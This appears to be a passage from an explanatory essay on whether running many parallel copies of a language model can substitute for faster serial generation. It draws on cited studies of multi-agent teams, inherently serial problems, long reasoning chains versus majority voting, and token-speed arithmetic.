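Amdahl's law also limits how much running many copies of a slow model can help, because copies only speed up work that can be split. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts each. When 18 parts were independent, teams typically finished about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, compared with a limit of 3.6 for five agents. When 16 of the parts depended on each other, the limit for five agents was 1.2, and teams gained practically nothing. A model that writes five times as fast would speed up the writing equally in both cases.

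Some problems can't be split among copies of a model, however many there are. Adding up a million numbers takes only 20 rounds if enough helpers add them in pairs. But in Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules turn each pattern of cells into the next, nobody knows a general way to find the millionth pattern without going through the earlier ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls such problems inherently serial and conjectures that they include the motion of many interacting bodies, decisions that build on earlier decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The paper notes that its argument concerns the hardest cases, so a parallel method may still solve most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

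Many short attempts at a problem can fail where one longer attempt can succeed. Suppose a path has 20 forks. A chain of reasoning too short to explore them has to guess left or right at each, so it finds the way about once in a million attempts, while one longer chain can check the forks in order. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that longer chains have an exponential advantage of this kind on certain problems about whether two points in a network are connected, and confirms it in experiments with language models.

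On ordinary benchmarks, the evidence mostly favours long chains over parallel voting. *L1* (2025) found that majority voting among parallel answers was almost always worse than one longer chain with the same total number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared parallel voting with chains that build on earlier attempts, using five open models and three benchmarks. The sequential method did better in 95.6% of configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that voting did far worse than written reasoning on tasks with many consecutive steps. However, the paper notes that voting does well in maths, which is on the list of supposedly serial problems.

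*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than a model forced to keep thinking after it would have stopped. This mainly shows that forcing a model to continue is a bad way to use tokens, and is weaker evidence about problems for which the model itself needs a long chain.

The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time to generate. At 50 tokens per second, one chain of 16,000 tokens takes more than five minutes, while eight chains of 2,000 tokens run in parallel take 40 seconds. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), sampling many short answers and picking one beat a single full chain of reasoning with much less delay. So when short attempts are good enough and there is a reliable way to choose between them, running more copies of a slow model can save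 time. For other problems, only faster generation shortens the wait, and at 750 tokens per second the 16,000-token chain takes 21 seconds.

Present models can't make use of unlimited serial time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how solutions to open-ended tasks improve as an agent uses more tokens. Agents improved more and more slowly, until one long run did worse than independent attempts using the same total number of tokens. Human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate. An agent that writes 15 times as fast would reach the point where it should start over in a fifteenth of the time, provided it didn't have to wait for its tools.
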